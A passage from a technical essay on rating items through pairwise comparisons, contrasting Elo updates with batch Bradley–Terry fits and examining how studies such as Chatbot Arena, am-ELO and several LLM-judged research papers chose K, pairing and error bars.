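In a small study the order hardly matters, because there are too few comparisons for the early ones to lose much of their weight. This fits the PluriHarms experiment, where each item had about 40 comparisons and replaying them in other orders barely changed the ranking. Beyond roughly 85 comparisons per item, the noise from ordering is larger than the sampling noise.

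A very small K also removes most of the order noise. With K = 4 and 50 comparisons per item, the noise is about 1 point, but three-quarters of the error in each initial rating remains.

### The first systematic study for language models

Boubdir and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) examined these effects for language models. They simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models, with a fixed probability that model A wins. They then shuffled the results, reset both models to 1400 and recalculated the ratings, averaging over up to 10,000 shuffles. They tested K values of 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64.

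With a single order, the ratings were stable when A won at least 60% of the time. When the models were close, their ratings often crossed, and a larger K made this worse. Averaging the ratings over 100 orders stabilised them, and adding more orders changed them little.

The noise formulas explain this pattern and show where averaging stops helping. The table gives the approximate chance that the weaker model is rated higher after 1,000 comparisons.

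| A's true win rate | One order, K = 32 | Average over very many orders |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 46% | 26% |
| 55% | 32% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 17% | practically zero |

If the stronger model has a 51% chance of winning each comparison, the weaker model still wins more than half of the 1,000 comparisons about a quarter of the time. Shuffling the order of those results cannot reveal the mistake and makes the wrong ranking look more stable.

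Boubdir and colleagues also simulated three models, comparing A with B and B with C but never A with C. They tested four pairs of win rates at K = 1 and K = 16, using either one order of the comparisons or 100 orders. The table converts their ratings into gaps, with A's lead over B first and B's lead over C second. A negative gap means the weaker model finished ahead.

| Win rates (A over B, B over C) | True gaps | K = 1, one order | K = 1, 100 orders | K = 16, one order | K = 16, 100 orders |
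|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 75% | 191, 191 | 149, 120 | 118, 149 | 270, 213 | 178, 198 |
| 75%, 51% | 191, 7 | 165, −23 | 153, −19 | 130, 67 | 185, 8 |
| 51%, 75% | 7, 191 | −17, 148 | −20, 142 | −41, 202 | 7, 166 |
| 54%, 51% | 28, 7 | 36, 7 | 26, 6 | 21, −20 | 40, 18 |

They took the wrong orders as evidence that Elo ratings do not always preserve transitivity, but the simulated preferences contained no cycles, and the results could not have contained one because A never met C. The errors have two other causes.

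With K = 1, the ratings had not settled after 1,000 comparisons per pair. A 75% win rate should produce a lead of 191 points, but applying the average update over that many comparisons gives a lead of only about 135. The two gaps in the first row average 134 with 100 orders.

The same calculation reproduces the wrong order in the second row. B drops at once because it keeps losing to A, while C drops only later, when it loses to B, whose rating is by then too low. After 1,000 comparisons per pair, B should still be about 15 points below C, close to the 19 in the table. B would overtake C only after nearly 2,000 comparisons per pair. Averaging over orders does not help, because every order has the same problem.

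With K = 16 and a single order of comparisons, the ranking errors come from noise. The gap between two items has a standard deviation of about 53 points, so errors of 48 and 27 points are ordinary. Averaging over 100 orders of comparisons removed most of that noise, and all four rows were then ranked correctly.

Their advice follows from these experiments:

- Average over at least 100 orders.
- Use a smaller K when models are close.
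- Use a larger K when there are clear winners.
- Do not assume transitivity.

Averaging over orders is good advice if a researcher has to use Elo. The advice on K is hard to follow, because a set of items usually contains both close and distant pairs, and the researcher doesn't know in advance which are which. In the table, K = 1 failed for the close pair because a distant pair was present. A moderate K is safer with averaging, because it removes the error from the initial ratings, and averaging over shuffled orders removes the order noise.

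They also tested human votes from Chatbot Arena, using 300 decisive votes for each of ten pairs of models. The ratings of Claude-1 and Claude-2.1, which split their votes 59% to 41%, were consistent under every setting. Two versions of GPT-4, which split theirs 51% to 49%, changed places when K was high and the votes were processed in only one order. The first version of the study found the same contrast with two families of older open models, Flan and Dolly. But 51% of 300 votes is 153 to 147, and the 95% interval for the true win rate runs from about 45% to 57%, so no method of calculation could establish from these votes which version of GPT-4 people preferred.

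### What shuffling leaves out

Researchers were averaging Elo ratings over different orders of the same comparisons before the practice was used for language models, and it is still common. In 2018, Clark and colleagues averaged the ratings of their photographs of men over 100 orders. More recently, DiscoGen replayed its comparisons in 1,000 random orders, and the PluriHarms experiment averaged over ten.

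The average is a reasonable estimate, but shuffles do not measure its uncertainty. To estimate that, the researcher can use the *bootstrap*, which draws a new set of comparisons at random from the real ones, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, recalculating the ratings each time. The spread of the results approximates how much the ratings would vary if the judge made a new set of comparisons.

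Suppose A beats B in 550 of 1,000 comparisons, which gives A a lead of 35 points. The table compares the possible error bars for that lead. The shuffles use Elo at K = 32.

| Error bar | Size (points) |
|---|---|
| Spread of the lead from one order to another | 74 |
| Standard error of the average over 100 orders | 7.4 |
| Standard error of the average over 10,000 orders | 0.7 |
| Bootstrap of a batch fit | 11 |

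The spread between orders is too wide an error bar for the averaged rating, because it measures the noise of a single pass, which averaging has already removed. The standard error of the average is too narrow if there are enough shuffles, since a researcher can make it as small as desired by adding more shuffles, without collecting any new judgments. The ± figures in the three-model experiment are standard errors of this kind. They are about 3 points at K = 16, while the sampling error in the lead of a model that wins 75% of 1,000 comparisons is about 13 points.

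Bootstrapping a single Elo pass gives a spread that still includes order noise, because each resampled set is also in a new order. Averaging over many orders within each resampled set would fix this, but a batch fit gives the same information with far less computation.

As in a split-half check, the researcher should keep both verdicts on a pair together and, if many people judged, resample each person's verdicts as a group. Even then, the bootstrap measures only random variation in the data, not whether the judge is biased or the choice of pairs has distorted the ratings.

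### Fitting all comparisons at once

As the section on K explained, a batch fit chooses the ratings that maximise the sum of the log-likelihoods of all $N$ comparisons:

$$\ln L = \sum_{c=1}^{N}\Big[S_c \ln E_c + (1-S_c)\ln(1-E_c)\Big]$$

Here $S_c$ is the result of comparison $c$ for one of its two items, and $E_c$ is that item's expected score. The order of the comparisons does not change the sum, so it does not change the ratings that maximise it.

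One way to find the maximum starts with equal ratings and adds up each item's forecast score over all its comparisons. Items that scored more than their forecast move up, and those that scored less move down. The calculation repeats on the same comparisons with the new ratings until every item's forecast total equals its actual total. Elo makes the same kind of correction, but it does so after each comparison and never returns to earlier ones.

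In the cycle at the start of this section, every essay scored 1 point from two comparisons. Equal ratings give each essay an expected score of exactly 1, so the fit leaves all three at 1000.

Now suppose that A beats B three times out of four, B beats C three times out of four, and A and C each win two of their four comparisons. A has 5 points from eight comparisons, B has 4 and C has 3. The batch fit puts A at 1060, B at 1000 and C at 940. With these ratings, A's expected score is 2.34 points against B and 2.66 against C, which matches its actual total of 5. A's results against B alone would imply a lead of 191 points, but the even results between A and C bring the three ratings closer together.

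### When the fit has no answer

The likelihood does not always have a maximum. It has one only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other, as the section on pairing schemes noted. If one group has won every comparison with the rest, raising all its ratings by 100 points leaves the forecasts within each group unchanged and makes every result between the groups more probable. Another 100 points does the same, so the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the groups grows. A tie counts as half a win for each side, so one tie between the groups is enough to satisfy the condition for that split.

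If the log-likelihood has a maximum, the ratings that reach it are unique apart from the arbitrary zero point. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) states this result, which goes back to Zermelo. Once the researcher fixes one item's rating, the log-likelihood is concave, so it has no separate peaks where a calculation could stop too early.

*Regularisation* guarantees an answer by adding a penalty for ratings far from the average. A penalty on the squared rating is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any results, that the ratings follow a bell curve with a chosen standard deviation. Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, says it uses such a penalty to prevent overfitting and to make the solution unique when there is little data.

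The penalty strongly affects the ratings of items with few comparisons. The table gives the fitted rating, in points above the average, of an essay compared with ten average essays.

| Assumed standard deviation (points) | Ten wins, no losses | Eight wins, two losses |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | infinite | 241 |
| 800 | 688 | 234 |
| 200 | 318 | 170 |
| 100 | 162 | 96 |

A batch fit therefore still requires choosing a penalty, but the penalty's influence fades as the data accumulate, whereas a constant K keeps adding noise. A researcher can also estimate the standard deviation from the data, or report the ratings under two penalties to show which ratings depend on the choice.

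### Weighting the judges

Liu and colleagues call the batch fit *m-ELO*. Their main contribution is *am-ELO*, which also estimates how reliable each judge is. In the usual formula, a rating gap means the same for everyone. In am-ELO, judge $k$ has a separate multiplier $\theta_k$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_k(R_i-R_j)}}$$

A judge with a large $\theta_k$ nearly always picks the higher-rated item. One with $\theta_k$ near zero chooses almost at random, and one with a negative $\theta_k$ tends to pick the lower-rated item. The fit estimates the ratings and the multipliers together, so erratic judges' votes have less influence.

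The formula gives the same probabilities if every rating and the sign of every multiplier are reversed, so a ranking and its reverse fit the data equally well. Liu and colleagues rule out one of the two by requiring the multipliers to add up to 1, which assumes that most judges are sensible. Without this rule, five fits from random starting points produced two rankings in one direction and three in the other.

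They tested the methods on 33,000 conversations that Chatbot Arena collected between April and June 2023. They kept only people with at least 50 votes, which left 42 voters, 20 models and 4,321 votes, about 13% of the data. The table shows how well each method predicted votes. Lower squared error and higher AUC are better. AUC measures how well the forecasts separate wins from losses.

| Method | Squared error | AUC |
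|---|---|---|
| Elo, average of 1,000 shuffles | 0.1238 ± 0.0031 | 0.7492 ± 0.0068 |
| m-ELO (batch fit) | 0.1234 ± 0.0029 | 0.7503 ± 0.0066 |
| am-ELO (batch fit with judge multipliers) | 0.1208 ± 0.0034 | 0.7581 ± 0.0067 |

Averaged Elo and the batch fit give nearly identical results, as the noise formulas predict when each item has several hundred comparisons. The gain from am-ELO is about as large as the ± figures, so these data are only weak evidence for it.

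Some closely rated models did change places. Averaged Elo put Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, while both batch fits put Vicuna ahead. Liu and colleagues argue that the batch fits are right, because Koala gained too much credit in Elo for its many wins against weak models. Their published counts are compatible with either order. Koala won 46 of 253 votes against stronger models and 147 of 207 against weaker ones, while Vicuna won 46 of 194 and 66 of 108. A rough calculation from these pooled figures puts the two models within 10 points of each other, with a standard error of nearly 30.

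A simulation gives stronger support for the multipliers. Liu and colleagues corrupted some judges' votes, for example by flipping them or turning them all into ties, and measured how much the ranking changed. Compared with both Elo and m-ELO, am-ELO reduced the inconsistency to 30%. It also gave nearly all the corrupted judges a negative multiplier. The plain batch fit had no such advantage over Elo, because ignoring the order of comparisons does not correct for bad judges.

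The multiplier measures agreement with the other judges, not accuracy. An expert who notices errors that everyone else misses would have a low multiplier, and judges who share a preference for long answers would have high ones. If one language model makes all the comparisons, its single multiplier only changes the scale.

### A comparison of four methods

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared Elo and the Bradley–Terry model with two other methods, Glicko and a Markov chain. Glicko is a variant of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The Markov chain ranks items by how often an imaginary walker, who tends to move from losers to winners, visits each one.

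The data came from two collections of human votes. Chatbot Arena had 57 models and 244,978 votes, with 954 to 30,416 per model. SLAM had 11 models and 2,858 votes, spread almost evenly. The transitivity columns give the share of triples in which A beat B, B beat C, and the final ranking kept that order. The F1 columns compare forecast and actual win counts in a quarter of the data held back from the fit, and a perfect score is 1.

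| Method | Transitivity, Arena | Transitivity, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Daynauth and colleagues recommend the Bradley–Terry model for small datasets and for large, evenly spread ones, and Glicko for large, uneven ones. They advise against Elo altogether because its results changed most when they varied its settings. The best K was below the usual 32, as expected when each item has hundreds or thousands of comparisons.

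The Bradley–Terry model's low forecasting score on the Arena data is more likely to come from a difference in how the calculations handled the data, such as the treatment of ties, than from the model itself. The low score has been attributed to the model overestimating strong items with lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But in a batch fit without a penalty, each item's forecast total score equals its actual total on the fitted data, however lopsided its record. GPT-4 Turbo has more than 16,000 results, so its forecasts for a randomly chosen quarter of them should be close too. Elo uses the same curve, and Liu and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods on other Chatbot Arena votes.

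Their objection to shuffling has a similar weakness. They ran Elo twice on the SLAM data at K = 25, with 10,000 shuffles each time. Two models swapped places between the runs, and each one's rating moved by 12 to 15 points. At that K, ratings from single orders have a standard deviation of at most about 47 points, so an average over 10,000 independent shuffles should vary by only about half a point. The two runs cannot both have been such averages. The SLAM data can show only a limited amount about these two models anyway, because each had about 520 votes, which by the precision formula leaves an error of about 22 points in any difference between two ratings.

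Their case for Glicko is sounder, because it lets the step size depend on how much is known about an item. For an item with uncertainty $\sigma$ that meets a well-measured opponent of equal strength, the step works out as

$$K_{\text{effective}} = \frac{q}{1/\sigma^2 + q^2/4}, \qquad q = \frac{\ln 10}{400}$$

The step is about 350 when $\sigma$ is 350 points and about 14 when $\sigma$ is 50 points. Every comparison reduces $\sigma$, so with fixed items the step follows the shrinking schedule from the section on K. With an initial uncertainty of 100 points, the step at the $k$-th comparison is $695/(k+12)$. Glicko therefore loses far less information than Elo with a constant K.

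Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), an article about the study, warns that the Bradley–Terry model can make a new model look stronger than it is when models have unequal numbers of comparisons. This can happen in a fit without a penalty, as the infinite rating after ten straight wins shows. Glicko avoids the problem because its initial uncertainty works like a penalty, and a regularised batch fit avoids it in the same way.

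### Why Chatbot Arena changed its method

Chatbot Arena provides the best-documented move from Elo to a batch fit. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues launched the site in May 2023 with an Elo leaderboard (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). In December 2023, LMSYS, the research group behind the site, switched it to the Bradley–Terry model and explained why in a post, *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update*.

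The ratings from a single pass varied considerably. The team tried to find a K that kept ratings stable but still let new models rise quickly, and eventually averaged the ratings over 1,000 shuffles instead. This steadied the ratings, but the confidence intervals, which the team took from the spread between shuffles, were too wide. In *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, bryanyzhu (2024) also recalls a demonstration by Chatbot Arena in which replaying the votes in reverse order changed the ratings substantially.

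LMSYS gave two reasons why chess needs a running update and a leaderboard of language models does not. Chess players around the world need to update their ratings separately, while the site holds every vote. Chess players also improve and decline, while most language models stay the same. After LMSYS switched to fitting all the votes at once, the average ratings were very similar and the rankings almost identical. The main improvement was that the confidence intervals became wider for models with few votes.

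The new method assumes that models don't change, so LMSYS began to rate versions of commercial models separately. It rated GPT-4's March version at 1201 and its June version at 1152. The difference could be a real decline, but LMSYS said it might also have arisen because voters or their prompts changed over the summer, or because the March version had never been compared with models added later. LMSYS brought the March version back for new votes, and after 1,000 of them it was still performing well.

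As this case shows, a batch fit ignores the order of comparisons, so if the voters change, it averages the old and new preferences without any warning. Fitting the earlier and later halves of the data separately is a simple check. If the two sets of ratings differ by much more than their errors can explain, something has changed.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's research paper, names the Bradley–Terry model among its statistical tools, and the site still uses it. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the model has a good record with paired comparisons, is efficient to compute and accepts additional features easily. The company has since changed several details of the calculation:

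- **Intervals.** LMArena, as the company was then called, released the software behind its leaderboards. It calculates confidence intervals from a formula instead of a bootstrap and, with other improvements, runs more than 30 times faster than the old code.
- **Uneven votes.** Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. By the precision formula, that leaves an error of about 11 points. The fit also reweights the votes so that the ratings do not depend on how often the site shows each pair. This addresses the distortion from uneven pairing described in the previous section, provided that every pair has some votes.
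- **Bias terms.** Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a change in May 2026, when the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. Voters in those chats favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the same company as the earlier part of the conversation. The fit now has a term for each bias.
- **Ranks.** Arena also reports a range of possible ranks. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number whose upper limit is above the model's lower limit. If two models are clearly better and three more have overlapping intervals, the range is third to sixth.

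Bias terms are much easier to add to a batch fit. Because the fit uses all the votes at once, it can separate a preference for the left-hand answer from the strength of the models. A single pass of Elo would have to estimate the bias while the ratings were still changing, and it would not go back to correct its early updates.

### When the running update is still the better tool

A running update suits items that change, such as a language model in training, whose results from last week describe an earlier version of the model. It adapts when the source of the results changes, while a batch fit does not. Arena describes its online version as one that "never converges", and calls this both its benefit and its drawback. For items that change, the best constant K is about twice the typical change in strength between comparisons, as given in the section on K.

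Even then, a batch fit can follow the changes by giving older comparisons less weight. Elo with a constant K does roughly this, but the weighted fit lets the researcher choose how quickly old results fade and give all the comparisons from one week the same weight, whatever their order.

The running update also suits results that arrive in a stream and need an immediate response, because it changes only two ratings after each comparison and does not need the past results to be stored. Arena uses it in RedTeam Arena, which rates models, target phrases and players together, but uses the batch form in another project that rates models and their tools. The advantage is slight for a typical study of essays or job skills, because a laptop can fit 50,000 comparisons of 1,000 essays very quickly and the researcher will want to keep the raw comparisons anyway.

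Finally, a researcher may need provisional ratings during the study to choose the next pair. Elo is good enough for that, because an item whose rating is 50 points off will still be matched with a suitable opponent. The final ratings can then come from a batch fit to all the comparisons, as in HumorRank, with the precautions against adaptive pairing from the previous section. If the researcher will also use the provisional ratings to decide when to stop the study, refitting them to all the comparisons every few rounds is safer, since random movement in Elo ratings can look like a real change in the order.

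## What settings have published studies used, and what do they imply?

Studies that rate non-competing items often borrow K = 32 from chess and stop after 15 to 50 comparisons per item. With those settings, the final ratings can still depend heavily on the arbitrary starting value, and chance shifts a typical rating by about 50 points. How much this matters depends on how a study uses the ratings.

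Five studies cover most of the range of published settings. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) ranked job skills by their exposure to AI. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, mentioned earlier for its short runs, rated moral acts and then pairs of acts. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) used Elo as a second way of grading written answers. *Assessing novelty, feasibility and value of creative ideas with an unsupervised approach* (Kern, Wu and Chao, 2024) rated unusual uses for everyday objects. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) rated language models from their published benchmark scores.

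| Study | Items | Comparisons per item | K | Initial rating | Pairing | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson | 194 job skills | about 52 | 32 | 1000 | random, each pair in both orders | six language models, rated separately |
| *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* | 229 moral acts | about 15 | 32 | 1000 | random for the first 30%, then similar ratings | ten language models, rated separately |
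| Cruces and colleagues | answers from about 1,150 people | about 20 | 32 | 1000 | neighbours in rankings of ten | a language model |
| Kern and colleagues | 1,710 ideas for 30 objects | 14 to 18 on average | 16 | 1600 | few earlier matches and similar ratings | 64 people |
| Hudson | 288 language models | varies, replayed 20 times | up to 32 | 1500 | all models with a score on the same benchmark | none (the higher score wins) |

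The next table applies the formulas for fading and noise to the four studies that state the number of comparisons per item. All its figures are calculations, not results that the studies report. To make the rows comparable, the adjusted noise is the noise divided by the share of the true distance that the ratings have covered.

| Study | Initial error left | Noise of one rating (points) | Adjusted noise (points) | Error of a batch fit (points) |
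|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson, one judge | 9% | 52 | 58 | 48 |
| *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* | 50% | 46 | 91 | 90 |
| Cruces and colleagues | 40% | 48 | 80 | 78 |
| Kern and colleagues | 65–73% | 25–28 | 81–94 | 81–94 |

The creative ideas seem to have the least noise, but only because their ratings have moved about a third of the way from 1600 to their long-run values. A batch fit would make the skill ratings somewhat more precise but would hardly help the other three, which have too few comparisons. The formulas assume items of similar strength, random opponents and a judge whose verdicts vary as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A judge that nearly always gives the same answer adds less noise.

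### An index of job skills

Peterson studied whether the skills that AI helps to teach are also the ones it makes less valuable at work. The skills came mainly from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. A language model read two skill descriptions at a time and judged which skill would be more exposed to AI over the next five to ten years, or called them equal. It saw each pair in both orders, and Peterson counted conflicting verdicts as a draw.

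Peterson reports a total of 5,000 comparisons in the appendix but does not specify whether a comparison is a pair or a single call to the model. The procedure Peterson repeated 5,000 times includes showing the pair in both orders, so the total probably means 5,000 pairs and 10,000 calls for each judge. Each skill would then have had about 52 comparisons, and about 9% of an initial error would remain. If the total counts calls, each skill had only about 26 comparisons, and about 30% of the error would remain.

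There are 18,721 possible pairs of 194 skills, so 5,000 comparisons cover at most 27% of them. Random sampling repeats some pairs, so the expected coverage is about 4,390 pairs, or 23%, which is enough to connect all the skills. The 9% of the initial error that remains shrinks the gaps between ratings but barely affects their order. Noise is a larger problem. Under one judge, two equally exposed skills typically end up about 74 points apart, though draws reduce this somewhat.

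Peterson ran the whole procedure with six models, standardised each set of ratings, and used their first principal component as the index. This is the weighted sum that captures as much of the six models' shared variation as possible. Its published standard deviation shows how well the judges agreed. If all six sets of ratings correlate equally, at $r$, the variance of the first component is

$$1 + 5r = 2.26^2 \approx 5.11, \qquad r \approx 0.82$$

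The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the combined index a reliability of $6r/(1+5r)$, or about 0.96. This estimate is based on the index itself, so it holds whether the 5,000 comparisons were pairs or calls. It counts disagreement between the models as error, but not mistakes that all six share. If Peterson gave every model the same pairs in the same order, the models would also share some random error, which the estimate would miss.

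A reliability of 0.96 is high enough for Peterson's main use of the index, a rank correlation. Twenty educators rated how much AI would improve the teaching of various skills. Across the 90 skills they rated, Kendall's rank correlation between their ratings and the index was 0.377 (95% interval 0.251 to 0.486). The ordinary correlation was 0.524, and a noise-free index would raise it only to about 0.53. The educators' ratings are much less precise than the index, because the 90 skills received 152 ratings in total, fewer than two each on average.

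Comparisons between large groups of skills are also reliable. "Open" skills, which depend on context and judgement, scored about 3.4 index units below "closed" ones, which are procedural and easy to check. That gap is much larger than the error for a single skill, which is about 0.42 units.

The same error makes an individual skill's rank unreliable. Half of the skills lie between −1.77 and 1.71 on the index, or about 28 per unit, so a typical error moves a skill in this range by about 12 places. Two such skills need to be about 33 places apart before the difference between them is reliable at the 95% level. The index can support the claim that procedural skills are more exposed than open-ended ones, but not that a particular skill is the 60th most exposed of the 194.

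Peterson's many robustness tests all reanalyse the finished index. Removing two influential skills raised the rank correlation to 0.416, and filling in the missing educator ratings for the other 104 skills lowered it to 0.295. The correlation was 0.482 among skills with ratings from the English version of the survey and 0.385 for the French version. None of the tests varied K, the initial rating or the number of comparisons. Changing the initial rating would have made no difference, and with about 50 comparisons per skill, even the best constant K would have reduced the error only slightly. A direct-scoring version of the index would have been a more useful check. Peterson chose Elo to get a more robust order than direct scoring gives, but in the study of conference papers, direct scores agreed with human reviewers at least as well as Elo ratings did.

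The wording of the question deserves more attention than any of these settings. Peterson uses the index as a proxy for skills that AI will replace, but the prompt defines exposure as including both replacing workers and making them more productive. A skill that AI makes more valuable could therefore rank as high as one that AI makes redundant. More comparisons would measure exposure more precisely but would not separate these two effects.

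### Moral acts: how a short run can create an effect

In the study of moral acts, ten language models each made about 1,700 choices about which of two people, each described by one act, was morally better. The first 515 pairs for each model were random. After that, a program chose each pair by examining up to 500 random pairs and taking the one with the closest ratings, with a bonus for acts that had fewer than six comparisons and for pairs from different areas of morality, such as care and loyalty.

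This pairing probably leaves more than half of the initial error in place. An act compared mostly with acts of the same rating wins about as often as it loses, so its rating moves away from 1000 more slowly than it would against random opponents. In addition, between 16% and 20% of each model's comparisons repeated an earlier pair and probably added little information.

Averages over many acts are still fairly reliable under these conditions. Acts concerning authority had the highest average rating, 1019, and acts concerning sanctity (purity and disgust) had the lowest, 972. For one model, the noise in a gap between two groups of that size is about 10 points, and sanctity had the lowest average under all ten models. The true gap is probably at least twice the 47 points shown, because the ratings have moved at most half of the way from their initial value to where they would settle.

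The shrinkage is uneven, however, and this may affect the study's main finding. The researchers built 160 profiles, each describing a person by two acts, and rated them the same way, with exactly 15 comparisons per profile. They then compared profiles with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong to profiles with two minor virtues. The summed ratings of the separate acts were almost equal for the two groups, at 2119.0 and 2120.1. Yet the profiles with the extreme virtue were rated 35 points higher (95% interval 24.5 to 43.0), and they were rated higher in every model. The researchers conclude that the models give extreme acts extra weight.

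A judge that adds up the two acts could produce a similar result at these settings. Suppose that an extreme virtue should be rated 400 points above average, a minor virtue 100 above and a minor wrong 100 below. The table shows the average ratings of items that start at the average and have 15 comparisons with average opponents at K = 32.

| Item | True position | Rating after 15 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
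| Extreme virtue | +400 | +145 |
| Minor virtue | +100 | +49 |
| Minor wrong | −100 | −49 |
| Profile: extreme virtue and minor wrong | +300 | +123 |
| Profile: two minor virtues | +200 | +92 |

The first profile's true rating is 100 points higher than the second's, and it finishes 31 points ahead, but the ratings of the separate acts add up to 96 for the first profile and 98 for the second. The sums are nearly equal because Elo's logistic curve flattens, so in 15 comparisons an extreme act covers a smaller share of the distance to its true rating than a mild one does.

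The example is simplified, since the real opponents were neither average nor random, and one of the study's checks is evidence against this explanation. In 24 of the 200 combinations of model and selected act, the act had won or lost every comparison, so its rating understated how extreme it was. If these ratings were the cause, the effect should have shrunk when the researchers dropped the profiles containing those acts, but it grew to 42.6 points. The check does not rule out the explanation, though, because the remaining extreme acts still have ratings that are too close to the average.

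The researchers also simulated a judge that adds exactly, to see how well their procedure recovered a known relationship between the two sets of ratings. The procedure returned an average slope of 0.973, where the correct value was 1. But the simulation took the models' existing act ratings as the true values, and those had already shrunk unevenly. A batch fit to the recorded choices, with a weak penalty for the acts that won or lost every time, would be a better test and would need no new judgements.

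### Grading answers by ranking them in tens

Cruces and colleagues asked adults in Argentina to answer an email from a boss about a business problem, with or without an AI assistant. A language model graded each answer ten times against a detailed marking scheme, and the researchers averaged the grades. They also hired an independent researcher to grade the answers by other methods, one of which used Elo.

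In an independent researcher's experiment, the Elo method used a language model to rank ten answers at a time, without ties. A ranking of ten implies 45 comparisons, but the experiment used only the nine between answers ranked next to each other. Each answer appeared in roughly 11 rankings, which gave it about 20 comparisons. Each of the three versions of the task had its own pool of ratings.

Keeping only neighbours has a side effect. Every answer that comes second to ninth in a ranking wins once and loses once, whatever its place. By the linear approximation from the section on K, the two updates nearly cancel and leave

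$$\Delta R_i \approx \frac{2K}{695}\left(\frac{R_{\text{above}} + R_{\text{below}}}{2} - R_i\right)$$

where $R_{\text{above}}$ and $R_{\text{below}}$ are the ratings of the two neighbours. At K = 32, the answer's rating moves 9% of the way towards the average of its neighbours' ratings. Only the answers in first and last place gain or lose points directly, about 16 each if the ratings are level. The ratings therefore spread out from the two ends of the list, and answers of middling quality stay bunched together. The formula for fading, which assumes random opponents, is probably too optimistic about them.

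The published results fit this pattern. The Elo ratings had a rank correlation of 0.934 with the main grades but an ordinary correlation of only 0.784, so the two methods agreed on the order much better than on the distances. Cruces and colleagues observed that the Elo ratings spread out more among the best and worst answers, and they attribute this to the main grades being limited to 0 to 10, while Elo ratings have no such limit. The neighbour rule is probably another reason.

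These problems don't undermine the study's use of the ratings, which was to test whether AI narrows the gap between people with more and less education. By the main grades, the gap was 0.548 standard deviations without AI and 0.139 with it. Each of the four groups compared has about 250 people or more, so noise of 48 points in one answer's rating averages out to about 3 points for a group. Measured by Elo ratings, AI also helped both education groups and significantly narrowed the gap between them.

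The three separate pools are not a problem here either. Ratings from pools without shared items usually have no common scale, but participants were randomly assigned to versions, so the less educated participants without AI should be about equally able in each. Cruces and colleagues used that group's average rating and standard deviation in each pool to put the ratings on one scale.

### Why runs with different K agree

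Two of the five studies tested whether K matters, and both found that it made little difference to the ranking. In one, Kern and colleagues collected ideas for new uses of objects, such as an umbrella as a fish tank. Judges compared only ideas for the same object, on novelty, feasibility or commercial value, and Kern and colleagues concluded that K had "virtually no impact on rank order".

The choice of K probably made little difference to the rankings in this study's data, but the test was indirect. For each K, the study correlated the Elo ratings with scores from GPT-4, a language model, and found nearly the same correlation every time (about 0.64 for novelty). Two rankings that each correlate at 0.64 with a third can have any correlation with each other from −0.18 to 1, so similar correlations with GPT-4 do not show that the rankings were the same.

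In their other test, they shuffled the matches five times, ran Elo through all five copies in a row, and compared the result with the original ratings. The rank correlations were 0.98 for novelty and feasibility and 0.99 for value. But shuffling changes only the order of the matches, which accounts for about 3 points of noise with so few matches and K = 16, while chance in the judgements accounts for about 27. If the ideas' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, a new set of judgements would produce ratings that correlate with the old ones at only about 0.58. If the standard deviation is 200 points, the correlation would be about 0.85.

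The number of matches also varied between ideas, which a test of K alone does not show. For commercial value, it ranged from 10 to 21. An idea that should be rated 200 points above the average would reach about 37 points above it after 10 matches and about 70 after 21.

Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, designed a framework to help banks choose language models. It groups 452 public benchmarks by type of work. Whenever two models have scores on the same benchmark, the model with the higher score wins. K is 32 multiplied by the benchmark's weight, which is high if the benchmark still separates the best models, if many recent models have scores on it, and if the newest models do. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 on these three measures has a weight of 0.054 and a K of 1.7.

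Hudson compared this formula with a constant K of 32 and with two simpler weightings, in four areas of banking. The lowest average rank correlation between any two methods was about 0.91, between the constant K and the full formula. In a list of 288 models, that corresponds to a typical change of about 35 places. Some of the agreement is also easy to achieve, because the list runs from small open models to the strongest commercial ones, and almost any reasonable method would put those two groups in the right order.

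In IT management, the area Hudson examined most closely, the top three models under the full formula stayed in the top three under the simpler weightings, although the first two swapped places under one of them. Further down the top ten, one model moved four places. A bank choosing between the eighth and ninth models would therefore get a different answer if K depended only on how well each benchmark separates the best models.

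The test also changed two things at once, because moving from a constant K of 32 to the weighted version changes how much each benchmark counts and makes most steps smaller, which reduces noise. A batch fit with a weight for each benchmark would separate the two effects. It would also remove a risk in replaying the same results 20 times. Hudson treats the ratings as final because they hardly change between passes, but if every pass uses the same order, the ratings can repeat exactly and still depend most on the last benchmarks. At K = 32, the rating of a model that meets 99 similar models on the last benchmark keeps only about 1% of the effect of earlier results.

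Agreement between runs with different K is weak evidence of accuracy because the runs use the same verdicts. Suppose all the items are equally good and the judge tosses a coin. Each final rating is then approximately a weighted sum of the item's lucky and unlucky results, and K only decides how quickly the weights of older results decline. For two runs on the same comparisons in the same order, the correlation is

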